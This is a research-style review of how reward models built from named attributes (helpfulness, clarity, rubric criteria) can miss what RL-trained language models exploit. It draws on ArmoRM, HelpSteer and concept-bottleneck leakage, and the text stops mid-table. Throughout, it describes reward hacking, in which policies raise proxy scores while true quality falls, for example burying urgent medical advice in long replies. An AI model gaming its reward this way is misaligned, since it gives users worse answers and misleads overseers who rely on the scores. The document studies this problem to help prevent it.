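# Do human-named attribute lists cover what reinforcement-learned language models exploit?

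## From a list of attributes to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving each of its attempts a number, called the reward, and changing the system so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of chat assistants use this method on language models, programs that have already learned to write from a large body of text. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often compute the reward by testing the answer. Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no answer key, so somebody has to decide what makes a reply good. One common approach is to write an attribute list, such as "helpful, accurate, clear, not too long". Each item is a named attribute, a property of a response that people chose and described in words. Researchers disagree about how fully such a list can cover what a model learns to exploit.

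A parent might type "My baby has a fever", a prompt from the medical tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). One possible reply asks how old the baby is and says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs a doctor today. Another is a long, tidy article about fever with the same warning near the end. Developers show people pairs like this, record which reply they prefer, and train a reward model, which scores responses, to predict those choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early account of this method. Labellers picked the best of four responses, a reward model learned from their picks, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores.

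The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x, two replies y₁ and y₂, and a score r, it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The formula also doesn't include people's reasons for choosing. If people picked the short reply for its calm tone, and the reward model learned to detect calm tone, then that tone earns reward whether or not anyone listed it as an attribute.

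The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the objective as expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's. Best-of-n sampling is a substitute for this training that takes less compute. It draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. This also favours high-scoring replies, though it changes no weights, and the formula log n − (n − 1)/n places it on the same KL scale. Zhang and colleagues varied n from 1 to 405, which covers divergences from 0 to about 5.

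Reward hacking means raising the reward while moving away from what its designers meant it to measure. Here, r* is what people really want from a reply, and r is the reward used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls r* − r the proxy gap and defines hacking as optimization that shifts the policy toward replies where r is high and r* has dropped. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of r*. When any stochastic policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy alike. Almost every reward can therefore be hacked in this setting, so it is more useful to ask how badly and how soon. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a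 more practical threshold, which counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy. For a language model, the natural base is the model before reinforcement learning.

### Where the list enters the reward

Any reward can be split into a part that the list accounts for and a part that it does not:

r = w·a + u.

Here a holds the scores, one for each named attribute, and w holds their weights, so w·a is the weighted sum of the scores. An attribute scorer, either a trained model or a prompted language model, produces each score. The remainder u is the residual, and its meaning depends on how the list is used.

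The list can be the whole reward, in which case r = w·a and u is zero by construction. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) averages five dimension scores, so each has a weight of one fifth. Weights can also change with the prompt. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model with 19 attributes, learns how much each attribute should count for a given prompt. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria made for a single prompt, and a language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. For example, the rubric for the feverish baby might have two essential criteria (ask the baby's age, state when to seek urgent care) and one optional criterion (suggest fluids). A reply that asks the age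 and suggests fluids, but never mentions urgent care, scores 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the verifier the entire rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. That version did best in their tests. However, its ratings can again include a residual, since an overall rating need not equal a weighted sum of the criteria.

A list can instead supply one part of a reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, took a reward model trained on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of features. The features came from yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. OpenAI has used such rules as a core part of its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior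 with Rule Based Rewards*. In one version of their reward, Zhang and colleagues likewise average a single preference score with a set of attribute scores. In both designs, u is the ordinary reward model's score minus whatever part of it the listed attributes predict. The developers include u deliberately, and it can be a large amount of reward.

Finally, researchers can use the list to explain a reward model that has already been trained. They take a model that outputs a single score, rate many replies on attributes of their choosing, and fit the weights that best predict the score. The residual is the part of the score that the fit fails to predict. It can include reward for properties that nobody listed, noise in the attribute scorers, and effects that a weighted sum cannot express, such as warmth that raises the score of a reply to a frightened parent but lowers the score of a reply about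 tax law. A large residual is therefore grounds for suspecting that the model rewards an unlisted attribute, but it does not prove it.

Only gaps between replies matter, so the equation is easiest to read as a comparison of two replies. Suppose the list contains accuracy and clarity, each with weight 1. The long fever article ties with the short reply on accuracy and scores 0.4 lower on clarity. If the reward model scores the article 0.3 higher overall, the residual must be 0.7 higher for the article. Training will then move the policy toward long articles, although someone looking only at the list would expect it to move toward short replies.

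### The argument and the reply to it

The case against trusting the list is short:

1. People choose the attribute list.
2. The list leaves something out.
3. Training raises whatever raises the reward, named or not.
4. So the list can misdescribe what the policy learned.

Few would dispute the first premise, although people now often choose the attributes indirectly. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, from reference answers and design principles that the researchers supplied. The third premise nearly describes how training works, because the update uses a number with no labels attached. It holds only for properties that vary among the replies the policy actually writes and that add enough reward to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

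The argument depends mostly on the second premise, in which "leaves something out" can mean two things. The list may omit a property that raises the reward, or it may omit a property that people care about. Both are possible when the list only explains a reward or supplies part of one. When the list is the whole reward, u is zero, and nothing off the list can directly raise the reward. The argument then has to rely on mistakes in the attribute scores or on damage to things that aren't on the list. The conclusion is only that lists can mislead, and measurements are needed to show how often and how badly they do.

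The opposing claim is that a reward confined to meaningful attributes leaves less to exploit. An ordinary reward model is a large network that may have learned any regularity in the human choices, including accidental ones. If the reward depends only on a dozen or so attributes, most of those accidental regularities no longer affect it. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, argue that such a reward is less open to hacking because its features were "selected to be meaningful and robust". Zhang and colleagues add that a policy rewarded on several attributes has to balance them, because it cannot reach the top score through helpfulness alone. Anyone who discovers a missing attribute can add it to the list.

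A list of attributes can prevent much exploitation and still mislead readers about what remains.

### Three ways an unlisted property can matter

An unnamed reward is reward given for a property that is on no attribute list, and it is part of u. For example, Mu and colleagues found that some of their annotators, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, favoured the ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. A reward model trained on those rankings can learn to reward US phone numbers. Unnamed rewards need not be harmful, though. People may want the calm tone in the fever reply and have forgotten to list it.

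Scorer error is part of *a*. It is credit that an attribute scorer gives for something other than what the attribute's name describes. For example, the verifier ticks "states when to seek urgent care" because the reply mentions hospitals in passing. The name is on the list and the score is high, so a reader of the list would not notice the error.

An omitted quality is something that people value but the reward does not include, so training may reduce it. It is part of r* but not of r = w·a + u. In one reply from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, and the rubric had no criterion against placing it so late.

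Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a formal argument for worrying about omitted qualities. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, the reward depends on only J of them, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and collect more reward, so optimization would not have settled. In the fever reply, the omitted attribute might be brevity, since each extra paragraph makes the reply longer but gives it another chance to meet a criterion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this endpoint need not be bad, and they need further conditions to guarantee a loss. Real training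 also stops well before reaching it.

A complete list of attributes would not necessarily solve the problem. The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that the model covers only rewards that drop attributes altogether, and leaves out rewards that respond to every attribute in too simple a way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that objection and find a condition under which a reward that depends on every attribute can still lead to catastrophe. A reward can therefore include all the right attributes but combine them badly, which is a separate fault from leaving one out. An older scheme by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), classes this fault as misweighting, separate from ontological and scope errors.

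Other researchers make similar distinctions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate verifier failures from limits in the rubric's design. These correspond roughly to scorer error and omitted quality, respectively. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats neglect of unmeasured qualities and exploitation of a learned reward as separate mechanisms.

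The distinctions matter because the remedies differ, and an experiment can often tell the cases apart. An unnamed reward shows up when changing a property changes the reward even though the attribute scores are held fixed. Scorer error shows up when an attribute score rises but careful readers see no change in the attribute. An omitted quality shows up when people's judgement of the reply falls but the reward does not. The same property can be involved in more than one case. A reward model may reward length directly, whereas under a rubric length may earn nothing by itself but replies may lose brevity as a side effect.

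"Unlisted" can mean three things. A property may be missing from one particular list, as when a rubric has no criterion about length, which Go and colleagues include in theirs as "too-long". It may be missing from every list in use, as a preference for American hotline numbers plausibly was before anyone noticed it. Or it may be impossible to name, which is a much stronger claim. Absence from existing lists is poor evidence for that claim, since the preference for American hotline numbers takes only half a sentence to describe.

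Two methods find and name properties that nobody specified in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose, in words, behaviours that might explain why one reply outscored another. It then tests each proposal by rewriting the losing reply to add the behaviour and the winning reply to remove it, and checking that the score moves as expected both times. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first extracts recurring differences between replies from the preference data, then uses a language model to describe them. But Movva and colleagues warn that a short description rarely captures everything that activates one of their features, so part of a named property can remain in the residual.

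## How a score with a human name comes to measure something else

Conversely, a named score can include something that no name describes. The residual then looks small and the attribute list looks complete, even though the model is still rewarded for a property nobody listed. The steps inside an ordinary attribute scorer show how this can happen without carelessness.

### From a reply to a coherence score

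*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. About 200 contractors studied guidelines and worked examples, then rated 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 for coherence, correctness, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The paper defines coherence as consistency and clarity of expression.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained scorers on a second round of ratings. A language model takes in the prompt and reply, and its last layer produces a long list of numbers, called the representation, at the end of the reply. For each attribute, such as coherence or correctness, a linear layer multiplies these numbers by a separate set of weights and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared difference between these outputs and the annotators' ratings.

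The definition of coherence affects the score only through the annotators' ratings, so the score can rely on anything that predicts those ratings. The representation is used to score all five attributes, so it contains far more information about the reply than its coherence. Annotators may rate a reply as more coherent because they liked it for some other reason, which psychologists call a halo effect. Coherence may also correlate with an unrelated property in the sample. If the weaker models in the pool wrote both the muddled replies and the short ones, short replies will get low coherence scores.

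Annotators also disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement about coherence in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.17 to 0.43 after clearer guidelines and filtering that removed about half of all annotations. A scorer can learn only the predictable part of such ratings, which may or may not be coherence.

A prompted scorer uses a written instruction to a language model instead of ratings, so the wording matters a good deal. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria made scores much more consistent, and that a 5-point scale was modestly more reliable than a 3-point one. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judge assesses one criterion at a time to keep an overall impression from influencing every verdict. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, though,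 as when a scorer always gives clarity points for a calm tone.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers who study interpretable classifiers have named this problem and developed ways to measure it. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and another predicts the target from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to grade osteoarthritis and identify bird species. A person can read the concept scores, correct a wrong one and see the prediction change. A reward computed as w·a has the same structure, with attributes as the concepts and the reward as the target.

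Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the target that the true concepts do not. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always no, so the true concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network used the two scores to tell them apart with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The scores were soft, meaning they could take any value between 0 and 1, and they varied with how much an image looked like a 4 or a 5. Some of that variation happened to separate odd from even, although the first network had not been trained on that task.

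Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues is closer to the case of a reward with an incomplete list. The target depended on three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two were true, but only two of the concepts were named. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. A bottleneck model with soft scores for the same two concepts, trained on concepts and target together, reached 0.999. After training, each score also contained information about the missing concept and could predict it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

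*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't capture. During training, the "tumour grade" score may come to include signs of spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. The paper traces this leakage to several causes, including an incomplete concept list and a final step that doesn't fit the target. A reward that is a plain weighted sum could have both faults.

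Yes-or-no scores reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digit images than one might expect.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, put a number on leakage:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the target, c is the set of true concepts, and ĉ is the model's scores for them. H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about y, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The formula gives how much the scores reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the true concepts.

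For example, take 100 replies that are all clear, of which readers like 50. Knowing that a reply is clear leaves an even chance that readers like it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A clarity scorer gives 0.9 to half of the replies and 0.7 to the rest. Readers like 45 of the 50 replies with the higher score and 5 of the 50 with the lower one. Knowing the score therefore lets us predict whether readers like a reply with 90% accuracy, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits, even though the scorer correctly labels all 100 replies as clear with a cut-off of 0.5.

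To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare the classifiers' errors. On synthetic data, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the leakage they had added, but it was occasionally negative, which is impossible for an amount of information. Reward models pose a more basic problem because we have only ratings of a reply's clarity, not its true clarity. If a halo effect has already raised the clarity ratings of warm replies, the formula counts warmth as clarity and gives a leakage of zero.

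### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary in concept models, although most work on them treats it as a defect. Concept lists in real datasets are usually incomplete, so a model confined to them will be inaccurate. On this account, leakage is benign if the extra part of the representation holds everything about the target that the list misses ("sufficiency") and the information about each named concept stays in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept ("localization").

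The evidence comes from bird photographs and a list cut to 22 concepts. A model confined to the list identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A second model, with 500 extra unlabelled numbers, reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. It also used the named concepts in much the same way. For a typical species, 4.3 of the second model's five largest weights matched those of the confined model, while two training runs of the confined model matched on 4.5. The close match depended on a training penalty for errors the model makes after someone has corrected all the concepts, and without that penalty it fell to 2.0.

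Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in October 2026 with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that correcting a wrong concept can increase the prediction error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. In their experiments, this harm was greater with less complete lists. The special penalty reduced the harm when a person corrected every concept, but did not reliably do so when the person corrected only a few, which is how people would normally use such a model.

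The defence applies only partly to reward models. In the equation r = w·a + u, benign leakage means putting the unlisted information in u, where anyone can see how large it is, and keeping it out of the attribute scores a. A reward that adds attribute scores to an ordinary preference score has roughly this structure. When designers set u to zero and still train the attribute scores to predict human choices, they recreate the conditions under which the scores for two concepts came to carry information about a third.

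The bird experiments can't show what happens when a policy changes its replies in response to the reward, because photographs of birds don't change in response to the classifier. Leakage that is harmless for prediction can be harmful in training. Suppose a clarity score also partly measures warmth. That may make it better at predicting what people like, but using it as a reward will produce warmer replies, and the reports will show this as rising clarity.

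Scores can also carry information about each other, as when a correctness score partly reflects coherence. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leakage about the target can be useful when concepts are incomplete, but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Reward models that score many attributes with one network are prone to this second kind of leakage.

### Nineteen names on one network

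ArmoRM shows how a score with a human name can come to measure something else. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a Bradley–Terry reward model, kept its network fixed and used ratings from eight datasets to fit 19 linear heads to its representation. Each head is a set of weights that produces one attribute score. A smaller network then weights these scores according to the prompt, using non-negative weights that add up to one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, ArmoRM got 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its network.

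All 19 heads use a representation that earlier training had shaped to predict people's choices, whatever the reasons for those choices. If some unlisted reason for choosing a reply also helps to predict correctness ratings, the regression will use it. Zhang and colleagues make a related assumption in the theory behind their own shared-network design, that attribute scores taken together rise with the preference score. That correlation improves accuracy but makes it harder to say what each head measures. Sharing can also cause conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that neurons serving both helpfulness and harmlessness had a disproportionate influence on behaviour, and that models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one.

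Some of ArmoRM's names are also very vague. Two of the heads are UltraFeedback's "overall score" and Argilla's "overall quality", which can reflect anything that impresses a rater. Helpfulness appears twice, once from HelpSteer's human annotators and once from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. Wang, Xiong and colleagues reasonably kept both because the raters had followed different instructions, but as a result the same name refers to two different scores.

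They also noticed that most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen to make the correlation zero on UltraFeedback's replies. This removes a known problem, at least on average and for replies like those, but a policy in training may write different ones. The adjusted scores can also still depend on verbosity in ways that correlation doesn't measure, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept scores still leaked information after a method had decorrelated them.

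In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) criticize ArmoRM for repeating concepts, not testing them individually, and using a network already trained on the same preference data. Their alternative uses ten concepts, with GPT-4o judging which of two replies does better on each. They chose Llama 2 7B to represent the text because Meta released it before UltraFeedback existed. With networks that had probably seen that dataset, the concepts were strongly correlated in the representation, and concept labels brought no improvement.

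Their design still trains concept scores and preference predictions together, with equal weight, so a concept score can improve the preference predictions by encoding anything that helps predict the choice. Their tests of each concept's accuracy improve on ArmoRM, but the clarity example shows that a scorer can pass them and still leak other information.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* takes a plain average of its scores, so a reader can see exactly how much of the reward came through the score named "clarity", for example, but not which property of the text raised that score.

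### Ratings that rise and fall together

Even a perfect copy of the human ratings might not separate the attributes, because the ratings themselves overlap. The NVIDIA datasets allow a rough check:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
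| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

In the original HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 0.853², or about 73%, of the variance in helpfulness. A regression on all four attributes also accounts for 73.0%. Coherence has a correlation of 0.635 with helpfulness but adds almost nothing to the regression, so the correctness ratings already contained nearly all of its information about helpfulness.

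The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 makes a scorer harder to check. A scorer that copied the helpfulness rating and called it "correctness" would correlate at 0.943 with the real correctness ratings, and most developers would consider that an excellent result. Only about 11% of the variance would be left to show the mistake. Fitted weights wouldn't help, because shifting weight from one attribute to the other barely changes the predictions. But the two attributes can diverge in training, where a policy may find replies that were rare among the rated ones, such as a thorough and reassuring answer that gives the wrong dose.

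Low reliability adds to the problem for the weaker attributes. *Poolwise* (2026) compared single HelpSteer2 annotators with the others and put reliability at 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Coherence may be lower partly because its scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little difference between responses to rate.

None of this proves that the annotators confused the attributes. Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, and *HelpSteer2* suggests that correctness matters more once nearly every reply is coherent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, warns that raw correlations mostly reflect good essays being good in several ways, and are not evidence of a halo effect on their own. After adjusting for this on one set of essays, the audit estimated a median halo of 0.19 among language-model judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. The size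 of the effect depended heavily on the adjustment method.

Judges also differ a lot in how far they separate attributes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly, and about equally, on a single underlying factor. Such a judge may give a higher correctness score because the style is good. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found much more separation in two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Their scores on four criteria for summaries were about as distinct as experts' scores and far more distinct than crowd workers' scores. However, the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, and the pattern of their scores did not reveal which criteria they separated internally. A low correlation between two scores therefore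 does not prove that each measures the attribute it is named after.

### Inside ArmoRM and Skywork

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined the internals of ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model of the same size with a single output. Both picked the better reply in about 94% of a set of diagnostic pairs, but they disagreed about confident wording and formatting. Skywork gave lower scores to both (−2.08 and −0.95 standard deviations), while ArmoRM gave higher scores to both (+2.40 and +0.91). ArmoRM has heads for the style and readability of code, but none for confidence or for formatting in general. Each of these results rests on just two pairs of replies, so the signs are worth testing further, but the sizes mean little.

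The study also has some evidence in favour of separate attributes. Nadaf used pairs testing helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and for each quality listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the score. The average overlap between lists was 0.88 in Skywork, while the averages in ArmoRM were between 0.50 and 0.58. Training ArmoRM on named attributes seems to have made its components more specific to each quality, if these contributions are a good guide to what the components do.

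The components that linear attribution ranks highest may not be the ones that most affect a reward model's score. The score is an exact sum of contributions from the model's components, here 64 of them, and linear attribution ranks the components by those contributions. Activation patching is a causal test that replaces one component's activity on the better reply with its activity on the worse reply and measures how much the score changes. If attribution were a good guide, the two rankings would agree. The mean Spearman correlation between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

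On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the largest contribution came from a component in the final layer, but replacing it changed almost nothing. The largest causal effect came from the first layer. Nadaf's explanation is that other routes can compensate for a late component, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. The evidence is thin, with only one pair for each of three qualities in each model. For ArmoRM, Nadaf also used the plain average of the 19 heads instead of the weights that depend on the prompt. Still, the test shows that a breakdown of a score can add up exactly and fail to predict what happens when one of its parts changes. It doesn't show that ArmoRM's attribute scores are wrong, because it tested layers of the network rather than those scores.

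Names that researchers attach to a model's internal activity can also mislead. Nadaf extracted directions for "confidence" and "hedging" and added each to Skywork's internal state. Both raised the score, by 0.77 and 0.71 per unit, although the two are near opposites and Skywork had given confident replies lower scores. This may be because both directions contain something more general, such as fluency, that neither name describes.

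On replies like those annotators rated, a named score predicts the rating they would give under that name, with measurable error. But the named property may not be what produces the score, and the score may stop matching the ratings once a policy trains on it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* distinguishes changing a concept's value inside the model from changing the concept in reality. Setting a clarity score to its maximum shows how the reward depends on that score. Testing whether the score tracks clarity requires rewriting the reply to be clearer while keeping its tone and length the same, and then changing the tone alone. It is hard to change only one property at a time, since a clearer reply is often a shorter one.

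## How much of human preference and reward scores named attributes explain

Published figures for how much of human preference a set of attributes explains range from 30% to 93%. They vary partly because the datasets differ and partly because researchers describe at least four different quantities as the share of preferences explained.

Suppose 100 people each choose between two replies to the parent of the feverish baby, and the attribute list contains only accuracy and clarity. Researchers could measure how much the list explains in four ways. Coverage is the share of people's stated reasons that fit under either attribute, which might be 90 of 100. Prediction accuracy is the share of choices guessed correctly from the attribute scores, which might be 65 of 100, compared with 50 by chance. Recovered signal is the list's gain over chance divided by the gain of a reward model that reads the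 full replies. If the reward model guesses 72 choices correctly, the list recovers 15/22, or 68%, of the signal. Explained variance is the share of variation in the reward model's score that the two attributes account for, regardless of what people chose, and might be 35%.

So the same list could truthfully get 90%, 65%, 68% or 35%, depending on the measure. Coverage shows only that the list has a heading for most of the reasons people give. Accuracy and recovered signal concern what people choose. Only explained variance concerns the reward score that training raises and measures the residual u in r = w·a + u.

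### The noise ceiling

No list can predict every choice, because people don't choose consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time. If every pair in a dataset had a one-point gap, a predictor that knew the true scores would be right only 73% of the time, a limit called the noise ceiling. If half the pairs were ties and the rest had a two-point gap, the ceiling would be 69%. An accuracy of 68% would be close to the ceiling in that second dataset but far below it in one where people always agreed.

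The part of human choice that a list fails to predict is therefore partly noise, since the same person might choose differently tomorrow. It also reflects qualities that people reasonably care about but the list omits, and errors in the attribute scores or in how the formula combines them.

A model with one set of weights for everyone also can't distinguish stable disagreement between people from noise. Movva and colleagues studied this in Community Alignment, a dataset that records which annotator made each choice. Annotators overall preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference. Giving each annotator a personal weight for this one feature raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%, a small gain that required no new attribute.

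Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, may have reached a noise ceiling when it predicted people's choices from length, structure, hedging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy stopped at about 66%, and tuning the predictor changed it by less than half a percentage point. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long row of numbers, reached only about 59%. Prolific suggests that nothing measurable about the conversation explains the remaining choices. That may be true, but the plateau only shows that these inputs can't improve the predictions further. It could result from either an unmeasured quality or randomness in people's choices.

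Researchers can tell them apart by collecting several judgments of the same replies. HelpSteer2 has such judgments, and *Poolwise* estimates the reliability of one annotator's helpfulness rating at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Where a dataset has only one choice per pair, researchers can use a reward model's accuracy to estimate the ceiling. The ceiling is at least that high, but a better model might predict more. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters picked the preferred reply 68.6% and 68.7% of the time. Both may be close to the ceiling, or the dataset may be too small for the larger model to show an advantage.

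### Twenty-one categories of reasons

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports one of the highest published figures, over 89%, which measures coverage. The researchers used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. They kept 18,319 English conversations with a single question and a clear winner. For each, they told GPT-4o which reply the person preferred and asked for the likely stylistic reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct phrases and merged them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of conversations. Clarity appeared in 48%, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

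According to the abstract, these 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The body of the paper defines the figure more narrowly, as the share of the 4,469 distinct phrases that fall into the 21 categories. Even this definition is doubtful, because the paper's counts for the categories add up to 2,752 phrases, or 62%. A caption instead describes the 89% as a share of the dataset, which may be closer to what the researchers calculated.

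On either reading, the figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices. GPT-4o was given the winner before it produced a reason, and it could presumably have explained the opposite result just as fluently. The 21 categories include both "thoroughness" and "concise", so they can explain a win for either the longer or the shorter reply. Many of the categories are also very broad. "Clarity" covers 474 phrases, including "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery".

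To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 human raters 20 comparisons each, told them which reply others had preferred, and asked them to tick every reason that seemed to apply. The options were five phrases and "other reason(s)". Raters ticked "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

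That conclusion goes too far, because the raters were guessing at other people's reasons, and one of the five phrases was a reason GPT-4o had written for that comparison. Raters ticked this phrase more than 70% of the time, so they seldom needed "other reason(s)". The check does show that people find GPT-4o's reasons plausible, since raters picked them much more often than phrases drawn at random.

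Movva and colleagues use a more demanding measure of coverage, based on the reasons some annotators in Community Alignment wrote for choosing a reply. They had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with features they had extracted from the same pairs of replies. The explanation matched at least one of the four features that distinguished the two replies in 60.4% of cases, and at least one of four random features that did not distinguish them in 33.3%. Coverage figures are hard to interpret without a baseline like this, because a third of the explanations were vague enough, or the features broad enough, for an irrelevant list to cover them.

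### Features found by a machine and named afterwards

Movva and colleagues also predicted the choices themselves. Their method has three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each reply into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one reply's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild this difference from a few active features. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which reply has more of it. This step does not use people's choices.
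2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the replies, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers check that its labels correlate with the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression predicts the choice from the features. It passes a weighted sum through the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry formula, and fits the weights to the choices people made.

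Movva and colleagues also hold the difference in length constant when they estimate the effect of a single feature. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points.

Across five datasets, the features reached an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. The paper describes this as 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, yet the averages give a slightly lower figure:

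(0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 0.172 / 0.266 = 65%.

Both numbers are correct. The paper's figure comes from calculating the percentage for each dataset and then averaging:

| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
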